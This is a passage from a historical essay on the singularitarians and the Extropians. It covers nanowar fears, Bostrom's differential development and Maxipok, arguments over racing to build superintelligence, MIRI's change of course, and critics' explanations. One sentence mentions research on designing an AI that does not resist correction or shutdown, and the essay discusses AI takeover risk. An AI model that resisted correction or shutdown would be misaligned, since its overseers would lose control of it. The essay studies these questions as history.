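Others doubted that relinquishment could work. Kurzweil accepted narrow limits, such as a ban on replicators that can survive in the wild, but thought that banning whole fields of research would take a totalitarian government and would leave the work to the least responsible people. Paul Duguid and John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, complained that Joy had left society out of his forecast. Public opinion, law and markets often change how a technology develops, and protests had recently slowed the spread of genetically modified food.

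The treaty on biological weapons, which Joy cited as a precedent, offers evidence both for and against a ban. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make such weapons, but no major war since then has involved them. A ban that is sometimes violated can still save many lives if the world can survive the violations, but it is much less useful against a replicator that could destroy the biosphere after a single release.

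### Guidelines and active defences

The Foresight Institute wanted to make nanotechnology safe without giving it up. It held a workshop on the subject in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and published guidelines that it revised in June 2000. The central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in an uncontrolled natural environment. A designer could ensure this by making the machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The institute also discouraged designs that could evolve, and asked developers to encrypt a machine's instructions so that changing one piece would ruin the rest. It wanted only people who had accepted the guidelines to have the tools to develop such machines, although anyone could use the finished products.

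These rules would prevent most accidents if people followed them. Bostrom listed similar precautions in 2002 but saw that a military race could undermine them. Governments in a hurry may accept risks that careful engineers would refuse. A government may even make its weapons somewhat unsafe on purpose, because an enemy will fear a threat more if nobody fully controls it.

Foresight's members mostly relied on an "active shield" as the defence against people who ignored the rules. Drexler had proposed it in *Engines of Creation* as a population of machines that would find and destroy hostile replicators, as an immune system destroys germs. Researchers could develop it in small sealed laboratories that would let information out but destroy their contents if anyone broke in. He wanted the democracies to build assemblers first and use their lead to build the shield. His plan therefore depended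 on winning a race, as did the plan to build a superintelligence first. Yudkowsky did not consider the shield a real alternative because he thought it would never work against weapons.

### Choosing the order instead of the technology

Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that a complete ban on a profitable technology would probably fail. This hardly matters for some technologies. The ozone layer, for example, can still recover if a few factories illegally make chemicals that damage it. But a single breach of a ban on replicators might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

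He proposed that people should instead try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. Vaccines should come before engineered diseases, and defences against replicators should come before many countries can build replicators. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because it could help against many other dangers.

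Bostrom's position differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in allowing people to slow technological development. Bostrom also accepted the use of force. He imagined a case in which one laboratory has built an assembler, designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, and other countries are close behind. He thought nations should then agree to limit the use of assemblers until defences are ready. If a country refuses to join and persuasion fails, he argued, the others may have to attack it first, since its decision endangers everyone. He thought they should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to its people.

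The proposal requires someone to judge correctly which technologies protect people, and Bostrom's list shows how hard that is. He recommended more surveillance because it would help enforce rules, but warned that it might make a repressive world government impossible to overthrow, which he counted as an existential disaster. He also wanted to promote information technology, which AI is built from.

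His rule for all such choices, which he called Maxipok, was to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under Maxipok, a delay of a century would be the right choice if it made survival even slightly more likely overall.

### How doubt about the AI weakened the case for speed

When Yudkowsky told den Otter that people should hurry almost however unlikely a superintelligence was to be kind, he was right on his assumptions. Let r be the chance that a hurried superintelligence is kind, s the chance that a later and more careful one is, and w the chance that a war destroys humanity while people wait. If hurrying always beats the war, it gives the better chance of survival when

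r > (1 − w) × s

If waiting doesn't make a kind AI more likely, r and s are equal. Hurrying then gives the better chance of survival, however small r is, as long as there is any risk of war. With a 10% chance of a kind superintelligence and a 70% risk of war, people who hurry have a 10% chance of surviving, and people who wait have a 3% chance.

In 1999 Yudkowsky had reason to treat r and s as equal, because he believed that a superintelligence would discover its goals for itself and that it made little difference how carefully anyone built it. He later came to think that its goals would depend on its designers, in which case more years of study could make s much larger than r. The table shows how much this matters. Its first row uses figures close to those he gave in 1999, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

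| Risk of a fatal war while waiting (w) | Hurried AI is kind (r) | Careful AI is kind (s) | Survival if people hurry | Survival if people wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| 70% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 72% |

Doubt about the AI's goals therefore did not immediately defeat the case for building it quickly. If the risk of war is high enough, building an AI with even odds of being harmful is still better than waiting. The case fails if hurried AI is very likely to be harmful, or if the war is much less likely than Yudkowsky thought. He had changed his mind about the AI by about 2002, and nobody has since built the machines he expected people to fight the war with.

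There was still a reason to hurry, but it was now competition from other AI projects. If other people were going to build an AI without caring about its goals, a careful group had to finish first. Hurrying to do so might force that group to take less care.

### The institute changes course

The Singularity Institute began as an effort to speed up AI, funded by Brian and Sabine Atkins. In a note added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky gave up both the new industry and the idea of sharing the code. After *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's private team still meant to build the seed AI, but with a method for keeping its goals good. Sharing the code publicly would have made little sense by then, because another group might use it without that method.

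By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, it was working mainly on the dangers of AI. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought the subject to investors and scientists outside the old mailing lists.

One of its researchers, Carl Shulman, helped to make the case against racing. In a paper they summarised around 2011, he and Armstrong compared a race to build AI with the race to build the atomic bomb. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If an intelligence explosion packed many generations of technology into a few months, a country with a much shorter lead than these might be able to disarm everybody else, which would give governments a strong reason to race. The winner would get most of the benefits, while an accident would endanger the whole world, so each racer would take more risk than was good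 for humanity. The countries most likely to lead would be those that underestimated the danger or didn't care about it.

Shulman and Armstrong thought agreements to slow the race could help everyone, but would be harder to enforce than nuclear treaties. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which are difficult to inspect, and a country that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. They suggested early AI systems could help enforce safety rules, if those systems didn't cause a catastrophe first. The earlier Principle of Nonsuppression had instead treated attempts to slow a technology as sabotage.

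The institute sold its name and the Summit in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, the next month. It spent the following years mostly on mathematical problems, such as how to design an AI that would not resist being corrected or switched off. It no longer planned to build a superintelligence by a particular date. In late 2020 it announced that its main new line of research had made too little progress to continue.

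In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the halt, which is close to what Bostrom had proposed for assemblers in 2002. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now prioritised policy and public communication, and called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. This strategy needs almost every powerful government to cooperate, whereas MIRI's original strategy was local.

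One old objection to bans is now weaker for AI. Bostrom had thought a technology would be hard to control if it did not need rare materials or large plants. The most powerful AI systems need very large data centres filled with specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could find a site of that size. But better methods might later let people build an equally powerful system with far fewer chips, and a treaty based only on chip counts would not cover it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban research on better AI methods. That ban would be much harder to police, and it would restrict knowledge much as Joy had proposed.

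### "Build it first, and safely" in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have used a version of the original argument since their early days. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI later that year. Anthropic has likewise argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among the leaders. In both cases the aim is to beat a less careful company or country, not nanotechnology, so the objection that Shulman and Armstrong raised to racing applies directly.

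In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing. He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a ban and gives a different reason for not waiting too long, which is that about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Bostrom's calculation depends on this argument. Yudkowsky had used it as an extra reason in 2000, when he mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he would like them to stay that way.

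In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, they have about 1,400, because their risk of dying in any year stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

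The model allows only launching now or never, so Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the launch safer. At his starting death rate, about 2.5% of the people who would have benefited die during a year's delay. If the risk of launching is 20%, a year of research has to reduce it to roughly 18% for the wait to be worthwhile, ignoring the value of the extra year of ordinary life. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. He often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

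All this counts only the interests of people alive now. In an introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had left out the aim of reducing existential risk for the sake of future generations, and that this would matter to an overall judgement. Including it could reverse the advice. He notes in the paper that if future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they make humanity safer, which his Maxipok rule would also recommend.

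Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader expected people to remember its comparison with surgery and forget its assumptions. Bostrom replied that he was claiming only that the interests of existing people may be part of a reasonable view, not that they are all that matters. He has also denied that a 97% risk would be acceptable. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages slightly more than 40 years, but most people would not trade the rest of their lives for it.

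Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the simplest model and still want a ban because, in that model, launching now would cut life expectancy from 40 years to 14 if the risk is 99%. They do want people to build a superintelligence eventually, and have suggested first using genetic engineering to produce people clever enough to do it safely.

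## How historians and critics explain the belief

The people who made these plans thought they were responding to facts about machines, weapons and minds, but historians, scholars of religion and political critics have mostly looked for other causes. Some think the singularitarians were repeating an old religious story. Others think the fear suited people who disliked governments, or that it made an unpopular ideology look responsible. Which explanation fits depends partly on how many people held the belief. If most transhumanists were afraid, the movement's general culture probably contributed, whereas individuals' own reasons matter more if only a few were.

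### How many transhumanists were afraid

The Extropians' official statements were cheerful. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, September 2000) reported that their website listed "practical optimism" among the movement's values. Max More, the philosopher who founded the movement, compared the ideal Extropian to Nietzsche's superman but expected this superman to be benevolent.

Goertzel had argued with several Extropians and worked with one of them. He described Yudkowsky's plan for a self-improving AI and explained where his distrust of government came from. He did not mention nanowar or say that Yudkowsky feared human extinction, although 18 months earlier Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most. Goertzel may not have known about the fear, or may not have thought it important. Either way, someone who knew the movement quite well in 2000 could describe it without mentioning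 that anyone in it was afraid.

Goertzel was alarmed that some transhumanists who expected the human era to end didn't seem to mind. In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Hans Moravec how robots would affect society. Moravec answered that it hardly mattered, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and asked whether anyone now cares that the dinosaurs are extinct. Goertzel thought Moravec was partly playing devil's advocate. But the exchange shows that a person could expect machines to replace humanity without calling it a risk, so more transhumanists expected the human era to end than feared it.

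Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, was more frightened than almost anyone. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that people who want to build godlike machines would fight a war with people who want to stop them, and that it would kill billions. He still thought building the machines was right. Yudkowsky had also expected mass death and supported AI, but he wanted AI to prevent a war, while de Garis expected it to cause one. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), the sociologist James Hughes, who surveyed transhumanists for years, wrote that few Singularitarians were as anxious as de Garis or as optimistic as Kurzweil.

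Extinction was at least a respectable subject among transhumanists. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009) lists Bostrom and den Otter among those who jointly wrote the original version in 1998. That version said it would be tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. It said it would also be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through needless bans, and it did not indicate which outcome was more likely.

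The known surveys don't settle the matter, because they came later and asked about other things. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded as a more academic alternative to the Extropians, surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005. More than 1,100 replied, according to Hughes (2007) in *H+ and Religion*, and one aim was to find ten statements that people could use to judge whether they were transhumanists. In the association's next survey, almost a third expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, took this to mean that they were promoting technologies they expected to do great harm. But a cataclysmic social change need not kill anyone, and some members may have been looking forward to it.

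Reynolds also noted that only 46% believed humans and posthumans could live together in one society. He inferred that a majority expected conflict, but the other 54% would include anyone who was unsure.

Transhumanists also disagreed about the Singularity itself. Hughes reported that only a minority expected it by 2050. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* describes another survey, in which a third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. Fear of a deadly Singularity was therefore probably a minority view within a small movement, though the surveys don't show how small that minority was in 2000.

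### Yudkowsky's own explanation

Yudkowsky has described how he became afraid. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out* by Jerry Pournelle, a science-fiction writer who was answering predictions that the world would soon run out of food and resources. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he came to see history as a long fight by scientists and engineers against the people who had opposed vaccines, anaesthetics and steam engines. Anyone who told him that technology has risks as well as benefits sounded to him like someone who wanted to regulate it out of existence.

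In 1997 or 1998 he joined an argument about whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence. Some fellow enthusiasts said that defence would be easy, citing impregnable walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and made the same comparison with insecure computers that he later used against Freitas. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life from Earth might not survive. Until then he had known that individuals could die, but had acted as if intelligent life would always continue.

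Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry about nanotechnology did not change his plans. He had already wanted to build an AI as fast as possible, and now he wanted to do so before nanotechnology arrived. In 2008 he considered this a serious mistake, because he had found a new reason for an old conclusion instead of rethinking it. *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote in 1996, supports his recollection that the conclusion came first, since it already urged people to create something smarter than themselves.

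This admission is more damaging than most of the critics' allegations. It suggests that the fear did not produce the plan, and that he would have wanted an AI even if nobody had thought of nanotechnology. It doesn't prove that the new reason was bad, since people sometimes find good reasons for what they already wanted. But it does mean his willingness to hurry is poor evidence of how strong he found the case for hurrying.

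In the comments, a reader called billswift recalled that in the late 1990s he thought the chance of a nanotechnological doomsday was roughly even, and worried more about a mistake with a weapon than about grey goo. Yudkowsky was therefore not alone, although someone still reading his posts ten years later isn't a typical witness. Another reader, Lara Foster, did not see why extinction was the likely result. She thought it more likely that some device would poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, and that governments would then regulate the technology heavily. Most of the scenarios that circulated around 2000 don't include a smaller disaster that serves as a warning.

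*The Visioneers* (2013), by the historian W. Patrick McCray, also covers the quarrel over scarcity that shaped Yudkowsky's childhood reading. The book draws on archives and interviews to follow Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space colonies, and Drexler, who worked on space colonies as a student before turning to nanotechnology. Both men were partly responding to the fear that growth would soon run into limits. McCray uses "visioneer" for people who combine a grand picture of the future with enough engineering to make it look achievable, and then recruit supporters and money.

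McCray writes mainly about the hope, but his account also helps explain the fear. Drexler's readers belonged to a culture that took detailed designs seriously before anyone had built them. A reader who accepted that a machine could make almost anything cheaply had little reason to doubt that it could make weapons cheaply too. People who, like Smalley, thought assemblers were fantasy had no reason to fear them.

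The political theorist Apolline Taillandier has warned against treating these ideas as one doctrine. In a 2021 article in *History and Theory*, whose title borrows from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, she read transhumanist writings as several different stories about how the future will change. Her reading fits the disagreements between More, Moravec and Yudkowsky better than any account that gives them one motive.

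### The resemblance to religion

The most common explanation is that the Singularity is a technological version of the Christian apocalypse. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has developed this explanation in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular books about robots with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing and found three common elements. People feel alienated from the present world, they hope for a heavenly new one, and they expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. In the modern version, people escape their slow, forgetful and mortal brains by moving their minds into machines.

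Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) also reported a survey in which 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book on apocalyptic AI. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many roboticists told Geraci they had never discussed these ideas before. This is good evidence that the books found an audience outside the laboratories, and that most robotics research did not depend on them.

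But Geraci was mainly explaining hope about AI rather than fear of it. His principal texts are two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky is not among the other authors he names. Promises of immortality match the Book of Revelation quite closely. The fear most closely matches the time of troubles before paradise, a sequence that an essay from the Social Science Research Council finds in both AI stories and many religious ones.

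The singularity differs from a religious apocalypse in how the troubles end. In an apocalypse, God is certain to win, and the suffering is a necessary part of his plan. Bostrom's period of vulnerability might end with everyone dead, and he wanted to shorten it. The *Principles* also required that the event have natural causes and that a singularitarian want it for everyone, while an apocalypse usually saves only the faithful. But Hughes thought that in practice most singularitarians expected to be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines. His clearest example is Moravec, who wrote that beings who fail to keep up are "likely to be eaten", a view that is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's definition.

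Hughes called the Singularity Institute "messianic". He compared its members to monks trying to build a god that would protect everyone from killer robots. This seems fairer than the general comparison, because a small group did believe that its own work might save the world. But anyone who finds a real danger early will be in the same position.

The science writer John Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to a famous geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and was astonished that clever people could accept either. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called the 2008 Singularity Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also contributed to IEEE Spectrum's special report on the Singularity, published that June. The editors had mostly looked for contributors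 who had not already taken a side, according to the magazine's *Waiting for the Rapture*. Geraci noted that most of the contributors agreed that a computer could equal the human brain in principle, but nearly all thought it was centuries away. The AI systems of 2026 do not settle when that might happen, but they make an estimate of centuries look far too confident.

Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies* uses the comparison with earlier apocalyptic visions to cast doubt on the latest one, since none has ever come true. This argument has some force against promises of paradise, but it works badly against a prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

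The best short reply to this kind of explanation comes from an anonymous reader of *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on the critic Dale Carrico's blog. The reader agreed that singularitarians and believers shared some motives, but pointed out that people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for the same reason, and only examining the medicines shows which one cures infections.

Another commenter answered that the movement was a cult, so nobody inside it could examine the substance impartially. He recalled a programmer who told a mailing list in 2004, apparently in earnest, that he had almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI. Nobody on the list seemed to find this odd. The story is from memory, but it illustrates how a group can lose its sense of what is plausible. The cult charge is weaker, at least for the Extropians' list around 2000,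 where Finney, Brown, Fabulich and den Otter all publicly contradicted Yudkowsky.

### The political explanations

Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that transhumanists replace ordinary political questions with "superlative" ones. In the scheme IEET published, each superlative idea stands between a practical concern, such as consensual healthcare, and something people once attributed to God. Talk of superintelligence, for instance, replaces the everyday question of which claims people have good reason to believe. The passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* adds that such talk draws on the panic and greed that disruptive technologies already cause. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) also distinguished progress, which people achieve through political struggle, from destiny, which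 technology is supposed to deliver by itself.

Yudkowsky's choice between a superweapon and a superintelligence illustrates what Carrico meant. It leaves out treaties, inspections and other measures governments might take over several decades, which Yudkowsky dismissed with much less argument than he gave to the design of an AI. Carrico's criticism does not show that politics would have worked.

Other critics point to libertarianism in particular. By Goertzel's account, the large majority of Extropians wanted little or no government, and their doctrine explicitly excluded socialists. Hughes argued that belief in the Singularity suits such people, because if technology advances by itself and governments are too slow and stupid to prevent a disaster, only a few programmers can make any difference.

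Libertarianism explains the remedies well, but not the fear. Gubrud was as worried about nanowar as Yudkowsky, yet he wanted arms control and a single international security system. Bostrom was willing to have nations attack a country that refused limits on assemblers. The most libertarian Extropians were mostly cheerful, though they should have been the most worried if libertarianism had caused the fear.

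Hughes knew the people involved far better than an outside critic could, but he was also describing his opponents. He led the movement's left wing, which outnumbered its libertarians and conservatives two to one in his surveys. By his account, libertarians and Singularitarians pushed that wing off the association's board in 2009.

He reasonably asked why, if Singularitarians really expected unchecked AI research to end in catastrophe, so few had done more than give a few dollars to research on Friendly AI. He suggested this was because they had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near one another. For those who followed Yudkowsky, the Principle of Nonsuppression is a simpler explanation, since it ruled out stopping other people's research. Many people may also have enjoyed discussing the end of the world without quite believing in it, though mailing list posts make it hard to know which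 of them did.

### Whether the fear was a form of rebranding

In a more recent critique, Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism* that transhumanists made their project respectable by talking about its dangers. She calls this inoculation, because admitting an idea's faults in advance protects it from attack. In her account, transhumanists first promised to save lives, then found it more effective to warn of existential risks, but still wanted the same technologies. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the charities that do the most good, later carried these priorities into philanthropy and government. Her evidence comes from published papers, fundraising pages and a 2002 strategy document in which Hughes advised transhumanists to emphasise safety and accept regulation.

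Her order of events is roughly right for the public record. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, and promised solutions to cancer, AIDS and world hunger. But the mailing-list archives show that the fear came first. Yudkowsky was predicting nanowar to other Extropians in January 1999, three years before Hughes gave his advice. He had nothing to gain by it, since the other Extropians already wanted the technologies and many of them found his pessimism annoying. Talk of risk may later have helped the movement win money and influence, but that does not show the fear was insincere.

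Gleiberman also relies on Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculates that colonising our part of the universe one second earlier could allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. In her reading, this gave a reason to promote the old agenda under a new name. But Bostrom went on to argue that safety matters much more than speed, and that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Anyone who took that argument seriously would have to give up the 1999 plan, even if the argument shared some of the plan's hopes.

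In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, grouped transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced the movements further back, to early twentieth-century eugenics. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker combines interviews with criticism of the science. He describes a belief that technology will bring salvation, and says this belief flatters the billionaires who fund it.

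Many of the same people belonged to several of these movements, but those links do little to explain why anyone feared nanotechnology in 1999. The Singularity Institute's first backers were Brian and Sabine Atkins, and billionaires began funding it later. Accounts of the movements' intellectual origins also depend heavily on the author. Goertzel traced the Extropians to Nietzsche and Ayn Rand, while Hughes pointed instead to the Enlightenment and the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Hughes also thought most transhumanists considered eugenic breeding a foolish distraction. All of these influences were real, but none would have let anyone predict that the group would fear assemblers.

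### What the surviving record can show

These origins affect how much the belief's popularity should count as evidence for it, though none of them makes it false. If people are three times as likely to become worried when a danger is real as when it is not, then five people becoming worried independently raises the odds that the danger is real by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If four of them are worried only because they read the fifth, the odds rise by a factor of three. The singularitarians were much closer to the second case, since they shared a mailing list, a few books and often one another's drafts.

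The same applies to their critics. Gleiberman cites Geraci and thanks Taillandier for her comments, and Geraci cites Horgan. Several of them describe the Singularity as a religious idea, but they did not reach that view independently.

A dated message shows historians what someone was willing to say on a particular day and who disagreed, but rarely why they believed it. Interviews can reveal motives and private doubts that nobody wrote down, but people remember their past in light of what happened afterwards, and Yudkowsky's recollections of his early views do not always match what he wrote at the time. Close reading can establish that two texts have the same structure, but to show that one influenced the other, a historian also needs evidence that the later author knew the earlier text or had absorbed its ideas from another source.

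The surviving messages from the Extropians' list come disproportionately from people who felt at home there. In the mid-1990s newcomers could read the list free for 30 days and then had to pay an annual fee. Goertzel joined at about that time and suggested that compassion might be a universal value. He got a few angry replies and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, and did not pay to stay. Other people who disagreed with the list's general outlook presumably left in the same way.

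The surviving sources also come from people who liked to write. A subscriber who read about nanowar in 1999 and dismissed it without replying would have left no record. If ten out of a thousand subscribers post half the messages, and all ten are worried, a historian who samples messages will find that at least half express worry, even if the other 990 subscribers think the danger is nonsense. Yudkowsky wrote far more than most, kept much of it online and later became famous, so later writers quote him most.
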